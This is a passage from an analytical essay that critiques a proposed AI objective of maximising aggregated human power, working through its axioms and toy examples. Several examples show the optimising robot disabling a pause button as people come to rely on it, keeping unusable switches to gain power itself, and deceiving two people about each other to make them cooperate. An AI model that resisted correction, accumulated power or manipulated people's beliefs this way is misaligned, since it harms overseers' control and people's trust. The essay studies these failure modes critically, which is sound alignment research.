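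The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. If the graduate can choose between two jobs and is sure to get the one she picks, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit. If she can instead choose between two coin tosses, one between a and b and the other between c and d, she can get any one of the four jobs with probability 1/2. The sum would again be 2 at ζ = 1, but at ζ = 2 it is 1, which gives her 0 bits.

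Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. Suppose there are k outcomes, each of which is a goal. Someone who can choose any of them has log₂ k bits of power, and someone who faces one fixed outcome has 0. Someone for whom all k outcomes are equally likely whatever she does has (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. They also point out that ζ = 2 gives the measure a neat mathematical relationship to channel capacity, but neither argument concerns how much people value reliability.

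### Counting returns

If the graduate can attain any one of k goals with certainty, her power is log₂ k. So if each goal is a single job and there are no delays or mistakes, the measure ranks her agencies in the same order as the counting rule.

This follows from the axioms. Neutrality ranks {a} and {d} equally, as Pattanaik and Xu's no-choice axiom does, and I2 ranks {a,b} above {a}, as their expansion axiom does. Adding a job that is in neither of two sets raises her capability for it from 0 to 1 in both, and by I3 this cannot change how the sets compare. Pattanaik and Xu derived the counting rule from these three conditions.

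The measure is therefore open to the same objections as counting, that it ignores how good the options are and how similar they are. If the designer listed "travel by car" as one goal, two cars would no longer count as two options, but the designer would then have to decide which differences matter, as with empowerment.

The measure also counts goals that a person attains without choosing anything. The 2026 version requires every state, including the current one, to belong to some goal. Suppose a passenger is on a train that runs through four towns, and being in each town is a goal. At γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + 0.53 = 3.00, so her power is about 1.58 bits, although she can only wait. The 2025 version recommends a list of goals that avoids this, because every possible course of events fulfils exactly one of them.

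### The list of goals decides between S and T

The measure gives every situation a number, so it has to rank S and T. In S, the agent rules out one of three jobs and a coin toss decides between the other two. In T, the agent raises the probability of one job to 3/5. The table uses ζ = 2, no discounting and an agent that makes no mistakes.

| Situation | Each job is a goal | Every non-empty set of jobs is a goal |
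|---|---|---|
| S | 0.75 (−0.42 bits) | 4.75 (2.25 bits) |
| T | 1.08 (0.11 bits) | 4.00 (2.00 bits) |
| Job a for certain, with no choice | 1.00 (0 bits) | 4.00 (2.00 bits) |

On the first list, S scores 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75 and T scores 3 × (3/5)² = 1.08, so T scores higher. The second list adds goals such as "get either a or b". In S the agent can be certain of getting one of the two jobs in any pair, which adds 3. In T the probability is 4/5 for each pair, which adds 3 × (4/5)² = 1.92. Getting any of the three jobs is certain in both S and T and adds 1 to each, so S scores higher on the second list, with 4.75 against 4 for T.

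The list of goals does the work that a distribution of utilities does in Tarsney's examples, with single jobs standing for hard-to-please agents and pairs for easy-to-please ones. At ζ = 1, the sums for the second list are 5.5 and 5.2, which are eight times the averages over events in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

Weights on the goals can also reverse the result. If the goals on both lists count but each single job has more than about 3.3 times the weight of each pair, T again ranks above S. Heitzig and Potham propose their measure as an objective, not as a prediction of what people would choose, so Tarsney's theorem doesn't refute it. But a robot that used the first list would move an easy-to-please person from S to T, reducing her expected utility from 1 to 0.8.

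The bottom row is more worrying because, on the first list, a person with no choice at all has more measured power than someone in S. This happens because the measure gives so much weight to certainty. Yet in S she can always avoid her worst job, while the guaranteed job might be her worst. If utilities are independent and uniform, her average utility is 0.625 in S and 0.5 with the guaranteed job. A robot could therefore increase her measured power by taking away a useful choice and imposing a certain outcome. On this list, the same is true for any ζ above about 1.58.

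### Combining several people's power

For a group, Heitzig and Potham define present aggregate power as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum is over people and ξ is above 0.

Each person in effect adds 2^(−ξI) to a total, and P rises as that total falls. At ξ = 1, someone with 0 bits adds 1, someone with 1 bit adds 0.5 and someone with 2 bits adds 0.25.

The axioms treat everyone alike and require P to rise whenever anyone gains power. They also require that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. The formula then follows from further conditions on discounting and on separate parts of a single person's life, much like I6 and I7.

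The purpose is to protect people with little power. At ξ = 1, cutting one person's power from 1 bit to 0 adds 0.5 to the total penalty. Any gain in power by another person who starts with at least 1 bit subtracts less than 0.5. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in general, gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 people who start with 1 bit each cannot make up for such a loss.

This protection is limited. At ξ = 1, the robot should take away one person's last choice if doing so raises two others from two certain goals each to more than four. To protect one person against eight billion others with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 33. People who start with more power have less to gain, so if the others have 10 bits each, it takes more than 512 of them to outweigh the one person's loss at ξ = 1.

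Protecting people with little power can also greatly reduce the power of others. Suppose one person can attain 1,024 goals for certain and another can attain 4. At ξ = 1, the robot would cut the number the first person can attain to 8 if this raised the second person's from 4 to 8. Heitzig and Potham accept that their level of inequality aversion may seem extreme, but think the idea of minimal individual rights could justify it.

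People with equal power need not have equal resources. If each person's power in bits is proportional to her resources, the robot splits the resources equally. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, power instead grows with the square of resources, and the robot gives them all to one person.

The formula also penalises having more people. One person with 1 bit gives P = 1, but two such people give P = 0, although neither has lost anything. This makes no difference in the model, where the population is fixed, but it would matter if the robot could influence how many people are born. Heitzig and Potham say that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are unsolved problems.

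### Combining power over time

The robot's full objective also covers later times and uncertain events:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ], where the sum is over the steps u from now on.

Here γᵣ is the robot's own discount rate, and Pᵤ is aggregate power after u steps. When η is above 0, the robot's objective penalizes large swings in power over time, and when ρ is above 0, it penalizes uncertainty. The axioms also allow formulas that ignore or reward such swings and uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham choose to penalize both because of the incentives this gives the robot.

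Since every step adds a penalty, the total depends on how long the interaction lasts. Suppose one person has 3 bits at every step, with ξ = η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.9. Each step adds 0.125 before discounting, so the total over a hundred steps is about 1.25. If the next step instead left her with 0 bits and ended the interaction, the total would be 0.125 + 0.9 = 1.025. The robot would prefer this ending, although it leaves her with no power. Heitzig and Potham's examples avoid the problem by making bad states, such as a permanent coma, continue forever, whereas treating a coma as the end of the interaction would give the robot a reason to cause one.

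The robot maximises L only softly, meaning it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others, as a precaution against errors in the model and aspects of power that the measure misses. When the parameter that controls how strongly it favours higher scores is set to 5, an action that scores 1 bit higher than another is 32 times as likely to be chosen.

### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the robot's behaviour in several simplified situations. In one, it decides how many options to offer a person who makes mistakes. She is e^β times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular option, so she makes more mistakes on a longer menu. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). At β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 6:

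| Options offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

Heitzig and Potham present this as a robot that avoids overwhelming people, and it does overwhelm them less than one that maximises empowerment. But the person choosing still gets the wrong option 40 per cent of the time. For more careful people the best menu is longer, and their chance of success on it falls towards 50 per cent.

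The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and makes mistakes at the same rate when confirming, and γ is 0.99. Asking once raises her capability from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time then lowers it slightly, because it adds delay and more chances for error. The 2025 version recommended asking twice because its formula didn't discount the first round.

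In another example, the robot can do task A or task B, and a person can press one of two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, she has 1 bit of power. If it leaves them unlabelled, she has to guess and has −1 bit. If it does A without waiting for her, she has 0 bits. The robot therefore prefers to label the buttons, but if it couldn't, it would rather do A than let her guess.

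Whether the robot lets people switch it off depends on how useful it is. It will usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would then lose its help permanently, and usually enable a pause button. In one calculation, a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot disables the pause button if it expects her to pause it in more than about 1 in 11 steps. If she could attain only 50 goals without it, the limit would be about 1 in 100. By this calculation, the robot accepts less human correction as people come to depend on it, although Heitzig and Potham describe it as corrigible, meaning that it accepts such correction.

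The measure can also make a robot very protective. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person with 100 attainable goals might take a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. A far-sighted robot gives her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at each step is below about one in a million.

Two other examples involve behaviour that many people would consider unsafe:

- The robot opens boxes of switches, most of which have labels that only it can read. It hands over the switches that people can use and keeps the rest, so it gains more power than they do. If it has to use its own switches to open the next box, it does so.
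- Two people each do better by cooperating if they expect the other not to. With accurate beliefs, one of them succeeds for certain and the other a third of the time. If the robot makes each believe that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate and each succeeds three quarters of the time. The robot prefers to deceive them, because the weaker person's gain counts for more.

Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for false beliefs of this kind. They are unsure whether some of these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power. That argument depends on the measure capturing what matters about power, which is the point in dispute.

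The only experiment in the two papers is a small simulation in which a locked door separates one person from part of a grid. The robot isn't told which square the person wants to reach and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the method can produce a helpful sequence of actions, but opening the door would also increase most other measures of the person's options. The experiment doesn't compare this robot with one that maximises empowerment, and because it includes only one person, it doesn't test the aggregation across people.

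### Trivial goals and modelled people

Neutrality gives trivial and vital goals equal weight. Suppose the robot can preserve either a person's access to medical treatment or her ability to turn a lamp red, green or blue. If the treatment and each colour count as one goal each, the lamp adds 3 to the sum and the treatment adds 1. Splitting the colours into shades would widen the gap.

One of the 2025 paper's variants gives goals different weights, which could put the treatment first. The later paper also suggests that the robot could form beliefs about people's actual goals and use those beliefs as weights. Either change would require the kind of information that the original proposal was meant to do without.

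Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen list of goals can distort the measure, and that someone could manipulate it. They suggest treating every state or course of events as a goal, so that nobody has to choose a list. But this brings back the problem of the seven useless switches. Over three steps, a person can produce 585 partial or complete histories with the switches, but only 16 with the interface that serves her real goals. Without discounting or mistakes, the switches therefore score 9.2 bits and the useful interface scores 4. Like empowerment, the measure ranks the switches higher unless someone has already left them off the list.

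With a suitable list, the measure does have an advantage over empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. The first gives her what she asks for 90 per cent of the time. The second gives her the opposite 90 per cent of the time and fails as often as the first. An observer could infer her goal equally well from either, and her empowerment is the same with both. If she keeps pressing the same buttons, her capabilities are 0.9 with the first interface and 0 with the second. They prove that if a person's individual power is high, events must reveal a lot about her goal, but that the reverse doesn't hold.

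That guarantee holds for a real person only as far as the model of her is accurate. Small errors can have large effects. If the robot estimates someone's β as 4 when it is 2, it offers her 54 options and she picks the one she wants about 12 per cent of the time. The 2025 model also assumes that people expect the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption because it encourages the robot to make commitments, and they say it isn't meant to be realistic.

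They warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and lists of goals, leading the robot into wishful thinking. They call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach, and for tests in large environments with real people. They think such an objective might be safer than maximising an external reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that individual power, empowerment or goal revelation is a safe objective on its own, and warn that a robot maximising individual power could game the choice of goals.
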